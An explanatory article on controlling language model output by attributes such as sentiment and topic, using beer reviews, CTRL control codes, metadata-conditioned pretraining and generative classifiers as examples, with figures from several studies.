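# Controlling language model output by attributes such as sentiment and topic

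## What it means to condition a language model on an attribute

Controllable text generation is the study of how to make a language model write text with a chosen property. A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. The chosen property, called an attribute, might be a positive sentiment, a topic, a polite tone or the absence of insults. The value an attribute takes for a particular text, such as "positive" or "five stars", is a label. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes attribute control from content control, which covers things like length, format and required keywords. The survey calls attribute control "soft". A program can check a review's length by counting words, but it can't tell from a simple count whether the review is enthusiastic.

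Beer reviews are a convenient example because reviewers supply the labels. Each review on the website BeerAdvocate comes with numerical ratings and the category of the beer. *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews* (Lipton, Vikram and McAuley, 2015) used a large collection of these reviews to train a network that writes new ones with requested attributes. A request for a five-star review of a Russian Imperial Stout, a strong dark beer, gives labels for two attributes, star rating and product category.

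### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but the beer-review network of Lipton and colleagues uses single characters. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

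In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work this through for a four-word vocabulary with the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. If we replace their words with beer words, the text so far could be "The finish is slightly" and the candidates "bitter", "sweet", "dry" and "sour". Softmax gives these candidates probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, here "bitter", and tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Sampling draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "sour" turns up about eight times in a hundred. Sampling can produce strange sentences, because a real vocabulary contains many odd words that are individually improbable but together come up fairly often. A common compromise is to divide all the scores by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax and sampling. At a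 temperature of 0.5, "bitter" rises to 0.59 and "sour" falls to 0.02; at 0.1, "bitter" has 0.95 and sampling is nearly greedy. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution instead. Temperature changes how predictable a review is, but it doesn't let us choose whether the review is favorable.

After the program picks a token, it adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

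The same next-token probabilities also yield a probability for a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, one multiplies them together:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, x₁ to xₙ are its tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". If "bitter" has probability 0.44, then "and" has 0.30 and "dry" has 0.20 (the last two figures are invented), their product is about 0.026. The product for a full review is so small that programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, to avoid losing precision. The small values do no harm because, as Lipton and colleagues point out, the useful information lies in how the probabilities compare with one another.

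A text's probability falls as its length increases, and perplexity corrects for this. The perplexity of a text of N tokens is the Nth root of the inverse of its probability, so a lower value means the model predicts the text better. A model that assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three words at every step has a perplexity of 3. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that two models' perplexities are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical.

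### Three probabilities and the rule that joins them

The quantity p(x) is the probability of a text x when no particular attribute is requested. Reviews sampled from a model that learned p(x) from BeerAdvocate have roughly the same mix of stouts and lagers, and of praise and complaint, as the reviews on the site.

Conditioning replaces p(x) with p(x|a), the probability of the text x given the label a. A model of p(x|a) is a conditional language model. Its formula has the same shape as before, except that the label now stands in every factor:

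p(x|a) = p(x₁ | a) × p(x₂ | x₁, a) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, a)

The label therefore affects the whole review, not just its adjectives. After "I would", "love" should be much more probable when the label is five stars than when it is one star. *CTRL* (2019), which introduced a large conditional language model, notes that the label influences even the first token, where an ordinary model has no earlier text to condition on.

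The third quantity, p(a|x), is the probability of the label given the text. A classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, and a probabilistic classifier gives a probability for each label. p(a|x) can differ enormously from p(x|a). Suppose a review mentions a black pour, roasted malt and a hint of coffee. The probability that it describes a stout is close to one, but the probability that a reviewer of a stout would write those exact words in that order is close to zero, because there are countless ways to describe a stout.

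Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(a|x) = p(x|a) × p(a) / p(x)

The term p(a) is the prior, the probability of the label before reading the text, which we can estimate from the share of reviews with that label. Here, p(x|a) is the likelihood. A label is more probable for a text if people tend to write such text under that label and if the label is common. The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label is most probable. A model that generates text for a given label can therefore also help infer the label of existing text. Anyone who can compute how probable a review is under each star rating has most of what they need to guess the rating, and Lipton and colleagues use their network this way.

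Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of classifier generative because it models how each label could produce the text. A discriminative classifier instead learns which features of a text separate one label from another.

One can also read the rule in the direction of writing. If the label stays fixed and only the text varies, p(a) is a constant, which leaves

p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) × p(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, take this version as their starting point, because it makes a conditional language model out of an ordinary language model and a classifier. A good candidate for the five-star stout review has to be plausible as a piece of English, and the classifier has to find it likely to be a five-star stout review. Both factors matter. Without p(a|x) the result is just any review. Without p(x), as Dathathri and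 colleagues warn, the text drifts into improbable strings that fool the classifier, which for a beer review might mean something like "perfect perfect amazing stout perfect".

Bayes' rule is exact when all the probabilities come from one joint distribution of texts and labels. A language model trained on web text and a classifier trained on beer reviews estimate different distributions, so the rule does not guarantee that their product is a good estimate of either. Only experiments can show how well the combination works.

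The other caution is that p(x|a) covers everything that tends to accompany the label in the data, wanted or not. Liang and colleagues give the example of training texts in which positive sentiment mostly goes with science and negative sentiment with finance, so that a model learns a spurious correlation between topic and sentiment. Beer reviews could have the same problem. If stouts earn more five-star ratings than lagers, then asking only for five stars will make the text more likely to mention roasted malt. This is consistent with p(x|a), but the user often wanted a more positive review of the same beer.

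### Where the label can enter

Liang and colleagues classify control methods by whether they act during training or during text generation. The attribute label can enter through the training data, the next-token probabilities, the hidden states or the prompt.

The most direct way to model p(x|a) is to put the label in the training data. The model in *CTRL* learned from texts that each began with a control code, a short string that states the label. For the beer review, the code might be "Reviews Rating: 5.0". The model learns to predict each token given the code. Lipton and colleagues instead attach the rating or category as extra numbers to every character that goes into the network. Dathathri and colleagues object that *CTRL* requires developers to choose the codes in advance and then train a very large model. Reinforcement learning also happens during training, but it doesn't need labels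 in front of the text. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes how developers define a reward that reflects the attribute and adjust the model so that its output gets a higher reward.

Guided decoding changes the next-token probabilities during generation without changing the trained model. In the earlier example, "The finish is slightly", a classifier estimates how likely the review is to have the requested label if each candidate word comes next. The program then applies the second form of Bayes' rule one word at a time, multiplying each estimate by the model's own probability for that word. It rescales the results so that they add up to one and samples the next word from them.

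A hidden state is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes at each position of a text and each layer of the network. The scores for the next token depend on these vectors, so changing them changes what the model writes. The simplest change is to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that strengthens or weakens the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues instead use a classifier to compute a new adjustment at every step. Their method is hard to categorize because the guidance comes from a classifier but the change happens inside the network. Liang and colleagues group it with decoding methods, including those that only reweight words. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) has a separate group for systems that combine several kinds of control.

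Finally, one can ask for the attribute in a prompt, such as "Write a five-star review of a Russian Imperial Stout." Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt works by ordinary next-token prediction. The prompt is the beginning of the text, and the model generates every later token conditional on it. Prompting does not change the model's parameters. Plain requests are effective because of instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Without it, a model may treat a request as text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

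A control code and a prompt differ in how the model learns what they mean. During training, a control code is placed before texts that have the corresponding label, so the model learns the code's meaning from those texts. A prompt is made of ordinary words, so the model has to rely on what it learned from other text about what "five-star" implies about a review, which may not match what reviewers on BeerAdvocate mean by five stars.

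### Three questions about the result

The model might respond to the request with "Pours a pale straw color. Brewed in Munich. Easily the best stout I have ever had."

Controllability measures whether a text has the requested attribute. This review matches the requested star rating well, but its match to the requested category is doubtful because it uses the word "stout" while describing something that looks like a lager. When a request has two attributes, each must therefore be judged separately. Researchers usually report control effectiveness, which is the share of generated texts that a judge, usually a classifier, assigns to the requested label.

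Content faithfulness is agreement between the facts in a text and its source or the world, such as whether the beer really comes from Munich. A model can match the requested attribute and still get these facts wrong. Liang and colleagues state that sentiment control does not require a model to prioritize factual accuracy. Attribute and content can also be hard to separate. If the source is a lukewarm three-star review and the request is for five stars, the new text has to misreport how much the reviewer enjoyed the beer. Faithfulness can then only mean keeping the brewery, color and strength the same.

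Neither question covers fluency, since a text can be on topic and accurate but barely grammatical. Dathathri and colleagues therefore check separately for the attribute and for any loss of quality as the control gets stronger, using perplexity as one of their measures.

A control method is reliable if it keeps working across inputs, models and judges. An unreliable one might produce five-star reviews of stouts but fail at one-star reviews of lagers, or work on a small model but not on a larger one. It might satisfy one classifier while human readers see no difference. Results can even depend on how the output is processed before scoring. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* first strips the control code from the output of *CTRL*'s model and the prompt from the output of some others. Otherwise a judge could rely on "Rating: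 5.0" at the top of a review instead of assessing the text below it.

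## Training a model with the label as an input

### The beer-review network

Lipton and colleagues designed their beer-review network for recommender systems, which usually predict how many stars a user would give an item. They wanted to predict what the user would write about the item, so they trained a model of p(x|a) directly, with the label as part of the input. They called the design a Generative Concatenative Network.

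The BeerAdvocate collection contains 1,586,614 reviews of 66,051 beers by 33,387 users. The reviews are unusually regular, typically covering appearance, smell, taste, mouthfeel and drinkability in that order, although the site doesn't require it. Reviewers also have their own formatting habits, such as writing "Appearance:" in full, shortening it to "A:", or using hyphens instead of colons.

A network needs many texts with a given label to learn what that label means. For user and item labels, Lipton and colleagues kept removing inactive users and unpopular beers until every user and every beer left had at least 190 of the remaining reviews. This left 242,000 reviews for training and 27,000 for testing, written by nearly 1,000 users. For product categories, they assembled a separate set of 150,000 reviews, with 30,000 in each of five categories.

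The network is recurrent, meaning it reads a text one character at a time and updates its hidden state from the new character and the previous hidden state. The hidden state is its only record of the earlier text. Similar networks, such as those that write image captions, usually received their extra information once, as the initial hidden state, and had to preserve it until the end. That is feasible for a short caption, but a beer review runs to hundreds of characters, and the network could easily lose the label before finishing.

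Lipton and colleagues solved this by attaching the label to every character. If cₜ is the list of numbers that represents the character at step t, and a is the list that represents the label, the input at that step is

x′ₜ = [cₜ ; a]

where the semicolon means that one list follows the other. For the five beer categories, a consists of four zeros and a one. For the star rating it is a single number between −1 and 1. The repetition adds no information after the first character, but it means the network doesn't have to remember the label and can use its capacity to work out how the label affects the text. To generate a review, the user chooses a, and the program attaches it to each sampled character before feeding that character back in.

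Networks with label inputs were much harder to train than ordinary character models. The solution was to train an unlabelled model until it stopped improving, then copy its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) into the larger network. The only new weights connect the label to the first hidden layer, and these started at zero. A label multiplied by zero has no effect, so the larger network began with the same predictions as the unlabelled one and only had to learn how the label should change them. This saved days of training.

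Lipton and colleagues state that this procedure guarantees a lower loss than the unlabelled model has, the loss being the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. At best that applies to the training reviews. The results on test reviews were less tidy:

| Label given to the network | Mean perplexity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.22 |
| Item | 4.48 | 2.17 |
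| Star rating | 2.94 | 2.07 |
| User | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| User and item | 2.25 | 1.98 |

Telling the network which beer it was describing made its predictions worse by mean perplexity but slightly better by median perplexity. Lipton and colleagues call perplexity a "brittle" measure because it has no upper limit, so a few very badly predicted reviews can dominate the mean. The large gap between mean and median for the unlabelled model suggests that there were such reviews. The median is therefore the safer guide. Adding the star rating lowers it by only 7%, compared with 30% for the mean.

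Even a 7% advantage is substantial because perplexity is measured per character here, so the advantage multiplies with each character. For a 500-character review predicted at the two median perplexities, a model given the rating would assign the text a probability about a million billion times higher than a model without it.

Lipton and colleagues were surprised that the item label did so poorly, since the item determines the category and helps predict the rating and the names a review will mention. The user label probably did best because so much of what is predictable in a string of characters is formatting. In one example, the network generated a review of Shock Top Belgian White in the style of Mosstrooper, a user who spells out every heading and had not reviewed that beer in the training data. The network produced the headings in the right order and mentioned a golden color, citrus and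 wheat.

The sample that the network wrote for a five-star rating describes a deep brown beer that tastes of "roasted malts, coffee, chocolate, and coffee". The request specified only five stars, so the dark beer may be an unrequested association of the kind described earlier, although one sample isn't enough to show this.

### Control codes

*CTRL* applied the same idea to a much larger model and far more varied text. Its model has 1.63 billion parameters, and its 140 GB of training text includes Wikipedia in four languages, books, news, Amazon reviews and posts from 45 topic forums on Reddit. The label is now a token in front of the text.

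One label at the front is enough because the model is a transformer, a type of network in which each position can draw directly on any earlier position. Training still repeats some labels, because it cuts the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and puts the code for the source, such as "Reviews", at the start of each one. More specific codes, such as a star rating, appear only where they occur in the data, often at the beginning of a document.

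Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a)

The sum runs over all tokens in the training text. It is the ordinary language-model loss with the label *a* added to the condition. The model learns to use a code such as "horror" or "five stars" in whatever way helps predict the text that follows it, since the formula does not define the code.

The label can change both the content and the tone of the text, which is often what a user wants. Given the opening "A knife", the model writes a stabbing scene with a weeping spider under the label Horror, and describes a satisfied customer under Reviews. With no opening text, "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produces praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produces a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

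URLs give finer control. Many of the training documents began with their URL, so the model learned how the parts of a URL relate to the text, and users can make up new ones. *CTRL* shows three invented CNN URLs about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The 2007 URL produces a story about Bush and Blair, the 2014 URL Obama and Cameron, and the 2018 URL Trump and May. The 2018 URL brought up the right people and a topic that was in the news with them, but it did not keep the facts accurate. The story has Trump facing criticism in Britain "over his decision to leave the European Union", which was Britain's decision.

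The model also associates a code with features of its source that the code's name doesn't suggest. When the researchers combined the code Diet with the codes for English-to-German translation, the model wrote several connected lines. With the translation codes alone, the lines were unrelated, because the translation data consisted of single lines in shuffled order, whereas the diet forum contained multi-line examples.

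A code's name can mislead. *BOLD* (2021), a benchmark for social bias in generated text, traces the Opinion code to a subreddit where people invite others to change their views, and the Thought code to one called "showerthoughts". A user who asks for an opinion therefore gets text in the style of one forum. *CTRL* acknowledges that its model reproduces the "cultural associations" of its sources and that its training doesn't distinguish true associations from false ones.

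### URLs in pretraining

A model without labels is not ignorant of where a text comes from, since it can often guess. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training set that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The unlabelled model's prediction for the next token is a weighted average over the possible sources:

p(xₜ | earlier text) = Σ p(xₜ | earlier text, source) × p(source | earlier text)

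Suppose that "bitter" has a probability of 0.6 in a stout review and 0.2 in a fruit beer review, and that the text so far makes stout 70% likely and fruit beer 30% likely. An unlabelled model should then give "bitter" a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If the label says stout, the model should give it 0.6. With the label, the model doesn't have to infer the beer's style from the text, so a few stray sentences can't mislead it about the style.

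This suggests that labels could help a model learn as well as let people control it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They added metadata, which are facts about a document such as its source or date, during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict a huge collection of general text. They put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" in front of each document and computed the loss only on the document.

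They trained the model on documents with URLs for the first 90% of training and on plain documents for the rest, because most users won't supply a URL. When given no URL, a model trained with URLs throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without URLs. Adding the final stage of plain documents raised the average to 56.7.

Those figures are for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7, so adding URLs reduced the data needed by a third. The gain was 1.0 points at this size, 0.6 points at both 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and 0.2 points at 600 million. Gao and colleagues could do only one run per setting, so they estimated the random variation by repeating the last 10% of one ordinary run on three different portions of data.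 The average varied by about 0.1, which probably understates the true variation because the three runs shared the first 90% of their training. The result at 600 million parameters could easily be chance, but gains at all four sizes and on two other text collections are harder to attribute to chance.

The URLs also worked as controls, though their effect varied in strength. Adding a made-up address suited to each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, raised the URL-trained model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 but barely changed the ordinary model's. On one common-sense test without worked examples, the URL of a real trivia site gave a score of 60.9, and that of the forum 4chan gave 53.6. Putting en.wikipedia.org in front also made the generated text less toxic, according to a classifier. The ordinary model showed a smaller reduction, so part of the effect comes from what any model learns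 about the word "wikipedia".

The most surprising result came from replacing every URL with a random string, always the same string for the same site. The average was again 56.7, so the model only needs to know which documents belong together to learn faster. For controlling output, however, a person can't make up a useful random string the way they can make up www.factquizmaster.com, because the parts of a random string have no meaning.

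### Labels for learning and labels for control

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of metadata for both purposes. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The labels were full URLs, quality scores, or combinations of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article". They left one document in ten unlabelled and spread these documents throughout training instead of putting them at the end.

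Only the URLs sped up learning. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The benefit was larger when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, the URL-trained model averaged 47.8 on nine tests, and the ordinary model averaged 46.7. Without examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7. Fan and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier study on artificial grammars, in which labels helped only when prompts were long enough.

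They also tried Gao and colleagues' recipe, which puts the plain documents at the end of training, and found no gain over ordinary training. Gao and colleagues had found this order slightly better than spreading the plain documents throughout. The two groups used different data, models and test software, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results. Both found that URLs can help, but the best way to use them is unsettled.

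The topic and format labels gave the best control. The language model GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 prompts about health and 50 about history on a scale from 1 to 10. Supplying the label alone changed the score little, from 8.01 to 8.26 for health and from 5.35 to 5.23 for history. Adding classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the label, raised the scores to 9.07 and 7.15. An ordinary model given the same label and guidance reached 7.66 and 6.04, so training with the labels contributed to the gains.

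These scores are only indirect evidence of control, because GPT-4o rated the texts on coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, and the health label was paired with prompts that were already about health. The experiment is better evidence that a suitable label can improve a text than that a label can change its topic. Stronger but limited evidence of a change in topic comes from a few selected samples in which the model completes "Paris is known for" under guidance from different URLs. A medical news site leads to "150 years of medical excellence", and Reddit leads to cuisine, nightlife and cinema.

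*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that labels other than URLs can also speed up learning, contrary to a claim made less than a year earlier. This follow-up used nearly the same setup but more detailed labels. Quality scores had previously taken only three values in this data because the collection excluded everything of low quality. With an extra digit, the scores raised the average from 46.7 to 47.3, as did free-form topic descriptions. URLs raised it to 47.7. These figures are means over three training runs, so they are more dependable than the earlier results, which came from single runs.

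Fan and colleagues conclude in *Beyond URLs* that labels must be fine-grained to speed up learning, but the number of possible values can't be the whole explanation. The detailed quality scores range from about 25 to 50, far fewer values than the 576 combinations of topic and format that had no effect. Even five meaningless tokens, the same for every document, raised the average to 47.1. The researchers say they lack a clear understanding of why metadata work.

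They also tried putting the label after the document, with the loss now including the label. This helped somewhat, saving up to 20% of the tokens. But it trains something different. The probability of a text and its label together can be split in two ways:

p(x, a) = p(a) × p(x|a) = p(x) × p(a|x)

Putting the label a before the text x trains the model on p(x|a), which allows control. If the label comes after the text, the model learns p(a|x), which is what a discriminative classifier computes. Such a model may learn faster and predict labels well, but the label can't be used to control the text because the text is generated first.

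Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, ran an experiment that can separate how much control comes from training with labels and how much comes from understanding the labels as ordinary words. They trained models on news articles with or without the URL, country and continent in front, and kept everything else the same. Then they asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases census numbers, and supplied the country as a label. They counted how often changing the label from one country to another switched a model's preference from the first country's correct answer to the second's.

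The 3-billion-parameter model switched correctly in 24.13% of 1,700 pairs when trained with labels and in 21.36% when trained without them. The 1-billion-parameter model did so in 7.78% and 6.04%. Training with labels helped at both sizes, but the larger model without it did far better than the smaller model with it. A model learns a good deal about a common word like "Japan" from ordinary text, so most of the control for such a label comes from the model's size and from having the label in the prompt. Training should help more with labels whose meaning is specific to a data set, such as a BeerAdvocate user name, although Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test any.

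Developers have adopted the method for larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token. Its developers put the content type, language, domain and source in front of each pretraining text. They first included these labels in the loss, but later left them out so that training would concentrate on the text. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses five quality labels from "[low]" to "[high]", or written critiques that explain the rating, and keeps them in the loss. Gao and colleagues had found that including the labels in the loss slightly hurt performance. In theory, including them shouldn't matter much for control, since predicting a label that comes first only teaches the model how common each label is.

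### Labels must exist before training

All these methods require labelled texts before training begins. When Dathathri and colleagues compared their own method with the model in *CTRL*, they found matches for five of their seven topics among its roughly 50 control codes, but none for military or space. Adding those two topics would have meant collecting labelled text and training the model again, and the original training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores of a specialized Google machine.

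The beer network has a stricter version of the same problem. Each user and each beer has its own input, so there is no way to request a review by a new user or of a new beer. Copying the old weights and starting the new ones at zero might shorten the extra training, but the network would still need reviews to learn from. Labels made of ordinary text are more flexible. As the CNN examples show, a made-up URL can work because the model has learned its parts, but only if those parts have the intended meaning.

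Castillo and colleagues try to get around this limit by using so many labels that almost any attribute is some combination of them. They took 65,536 features that another program had found in the hidden states of an existing language model, discarded those that were unclear, too rare or too common, and grouped the rest. This left 844 labels for their 3-billion-parameter model. Each label can be marked as present, absent or unspecified for a short stretch of text, so the labels can change within a document.

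Castillo and colleagues also designed the training to make the model depend on the labels. A label can reduce the loss by at most the information it adds, beyond the earlier text, about what comes next. If the first half of a review is obviously enthusiastic, the star rating adds little, so training does little to make the model use it. They therefore spliced together pieces of text to make the earlier text less useful for predicting what follows. They also gave the labels a separate part of the network, which affects how the text is processed but isn't affected by the text.

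Requesting a new attribute then requires finding the right combination of the 844 labels. A user describes the attribute in a sentence, and a program translates the sentence into labels. Matching the sentence to the labels' descriptions gave combinations with a similarity of 0.03 to those calculated from example texts, where 1 would be a perfect match. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41, which is still far enough from 1 that the labels may misrepresent the request.

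Adding more labels doesn't make them more accurate. The quality scores in the two studies by Fan and colleagues come from a program that imitates a language model's ratings of web pages for educational value. "High quality" therefore means whatever that language model rated as educational, and a model trained on the scores learns to write text that fits those ratings. Human ratings are biased too. Lipton and colleagues mention that American lagers such as Bud Light are typically despised on BeerAdvocate. A network trained on those ratings has no way to separate bad beer from the reviewers' dislike of lager.

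## Running a label-conditioned model in reverse to infer the label

A network trained to write beer reviews for a given star rating can also infer a review's missing rating without further training.

### From likelihoods to a label

By Bayes' rule, the most probable label is the one with the highest p(x|a) × p(a) or, in logarithms, the highest value of

log p(a) + Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a)

The program already has the review's text, so it only looks up the probability that the network gave to each character or token under each label. For each label, it sums the logs of these probabilities and adds the log of the label's prior. It then picks the label with the largest total.

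In a made-up example where the only ratings are one star and five stars, a short review has a log-likelihood of −210 under five stars and −213 under one star. The review is e³, or about 20, times as probable under five stars as under one. With equal priors, the probability of five stars is 20.1 / (20.1 + 1), or 95%. If one-star reviews are four times as common, the log priors are −1.61 for five stars and −0.22 for one star. Adding these to the log-likelihoods gives −211.61 and −213.22, so the odds fall to about 5 to 1 and the probability of five stars drops to 83%.

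The prior makes a difference here because the log-likelihoods are only 3 apart. The gap can easily be much larger in a long review. If each character is on average 1% more probable under five stars, the log-likelihoods differ by about 0.01 per character, or 10 over 1,000 characters. The odds are then e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1, and a fourfold difference in the priors hardly matters.

This confidence would be justified if the network's probabilities were exact, but they are estimates. An error that recurs throughout a review adds up just as real evidence does. If the network has seen few one-star reviews and underestimates every character by 1% under that label, the error alone produces odds of 22,000 to 1 in favor of five stars. Such errors make the classifier poorly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match how often its predictions are right. It could give 99.995% for nearly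 every review and still get one in ten wrong. Training doesn't correct this because the loss depends on how well the network predicts characters, not on which label the classifier chooses. One remedy is to divide the gap by a constant chosen on separate labelled reviews. With equal priors, this lowers the stated confidence without changing the chosen label.

### What the beer-review network could infer

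Lipton and colleagues ran their network in reverse and compared it with a classifier based on word counts. The classifier predicts the label by logistic regression, a simple discriminative method, from the top 10,000 words and short phrases. These are weighted by tf-idf, which gives more weight to terms that are rare in other reviews.

| Label to infer | Network in reverse | Word-count classifier |
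|---|---|---|
| Author | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| Beer | 12.8% | 24.3% |
| Product category | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Positive or negative | 78.7% | 91.7% |

The network identified the author, out of nearly 1,000, slightly more often than the word-count classifier did. It did much worse at identifying the beer, although 12.8% is far better than guessing among at least 190 beers. This fits the perplexity results, where the item label barely changed the network's predictions, which leaves little basis for inferring the label from the text.

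For product categories, the paper's text gives the network's accuracy as 89.9%, but its table of right and wrong answers adds up to 4,447 correct out of 5,000, or 88.9%. The lower figure is probably right, because it also fits the 94.7% accuracy the paper reports for the network when stouts and porters count as one category. Word counts reach 96.5% on that version of the task. In just over half of its errors, the network confused Russian Imperial Stouts and American Porters, which are closely related beers.

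The sentiment test used 500 reviews with more than four stars and 500 with fewer than two. The network misclassified only 7 of the positive reviews but 206 of the negative ones. The word-count classifier misclassified 42 positive and 41 negative reviews. Lipton and colleagues conclude that their network predicts ratings and categories nearly as well as discriminative models. That is reasonable for categories, but on sentiment the network made 213 errors, compared with 83 for the word-count classifier.

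The network was better at ranking the reviews than at classifying them as positive or negative. Lipton and colleagues report an AUC of 0.88, which means that a randomly chosen positive review scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off between the labels. Suppose two negative reviews have log odds of −2 and +3 in favor of "positive", and two positive reviews have +5 and +9. The ranking is perfect, but a cut-off at zero mislabels the negative review that scored +3. Moving the cut-off to +4 classifies all four correctly.

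An error that favors high ratings would have this effect, since it raises the scores of good and bad reviews alike. Lipton and colleagues don't identify the cause. A better cut-off, chosen on other labelled reviews, would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it, because 12% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

Running the network in reverse lets the program infer a label after any number of characters, because the log-likelihood is a running total. The accuracy figures don't capture this advantage. Lager was the most probable category by the "d" in "Budweiser". The "f" in "awful" lowered the inferred rating, since the word could have been "awesome" up to that point, and the "c" in "excellent" raised it. According to Lipton and colleagues, a word-count classifier would need retraining to handle fragments such as the first 100 characters of a review. GeDi, a guided-decoding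 method, makes the same comparison between labels as it generates each word.

The network also handled negation in the examples that Lipton and colleagues chose. Adding "not" lowered the most probable rating for "this beer is great" and raised it for "this beer is bad". Because the rating goes in as a single number, they could try values between whole stars. The likelihood peaked at an extreme rating for "Mindblowing experience" and in the middle for "not the best, not the worst". These examples show that the network doesn't merely add up good and bad words, but they don't show an advantage over the word-count classifier, which can treat "not bad" as a phrase of its own.

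### How much labelled text each approach needs

The beer experiment compares a character-level network with word counts, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from running a model in reverse. Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) made a closer comparison in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, building generative and discriminative classifiers from the same type of recurrent network and testing them on six collections of news, reviews, encyclopedia articles and questions.

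When trained on all the data, the discriminative classifier scored higher than both generative designs on all six datasets. It scored 92.1% on news articles in four topics, compared with 90.7% for the better generative design. The gap was largest on Yelp reviews with one to five stars, where the scores were 59.6% and 52.7%.

With only 5 to 1,000 examples per label, the generative classifier did better in almost every case, except on one of the news collections. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan had proved in 2001 that much simpler classifiers follow a similar pattern, in which the generative one approaches its final accuracy sooner but the discriminative one ends up more accurate. The generative classifier may do better with few examples because it learns to predict every word of a labelled text, whereas the discriminative one learns to predict only the label.

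Ding and Gimpel (2019), in *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, repeated the comparison with more training-set sizes and found that the discriminative classifier tended to become the more accurate one at about 5,000 to 10,000 examples per label. They also improved the generative classifier by adding a hidden variable with 10 or 30 possible values, which the model learns to use without labels for it. In beer reviews, such a variable might separate brief five-star reviews from long ones, so the model doesn't have to treat them as one kind of text. On a dataset with four news topics, the addition raised accuracy from 37.8% to 61.4% with 20 examples per topic, but only from 90.0% to 90.1% with the full data.

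Generative classifiers also make it easier to add a label later. Yogatama and colleagues presented the labels one at a time and didn't let the models train on earlier examples again. The discriminative classifier learned to give every text the newest label, and its accuracy on the 14 categories of encyclopedia article was 8.3%. A generative classifier can learn to predict texts with the new label without changing what it learned about the others. The version that shared one network among all labels needed only two new lists of numbers per label and reached 95.7% accuracy. This advantage came partly from first training the shared network on the whole collection without labels.

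One experiment tested whether the classifiers could infer a label that had no training examples, using a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the label's name. The discriminative classifier never chose that label, while the generative one at first found only about 1% of the texts that belonged to it. After further training on its own guesses, the generative classifier found 83% of the sports articles in one news collection, but almost none of the encyclopedia articles about albums or office holders.

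### Results with transformers

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, extended the comparison to transformers. They trained five kinds of model from scratch on nine datasets, with three model sizes, seven amounts of data and three random starting points, 2,835 runs in total. Only one of the five is a generative classifier in the sense used here. It puts the label before the text, like the model in *CTRL*, and infers the label by scoring the text under each possible label. The discriminative classifier is an encoder, a transformer that reads the whole text and outputs label probabilities. The other three also learn to predict words, but they infer the label by predicting it directly, for example as a missing word at the end.

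Model size mattered as well as the amount of data. With one layer, every model performed close to chance when labelled data was scarce, and only the encoder improved much with more data. A generative classifier has to learn how people write before it can tell labels apart, and one layer may be too small for that. With twelve layers, the generative classifier beat the encoder when labelled data was scarce, but its advantage shrank as the amount of data grew.

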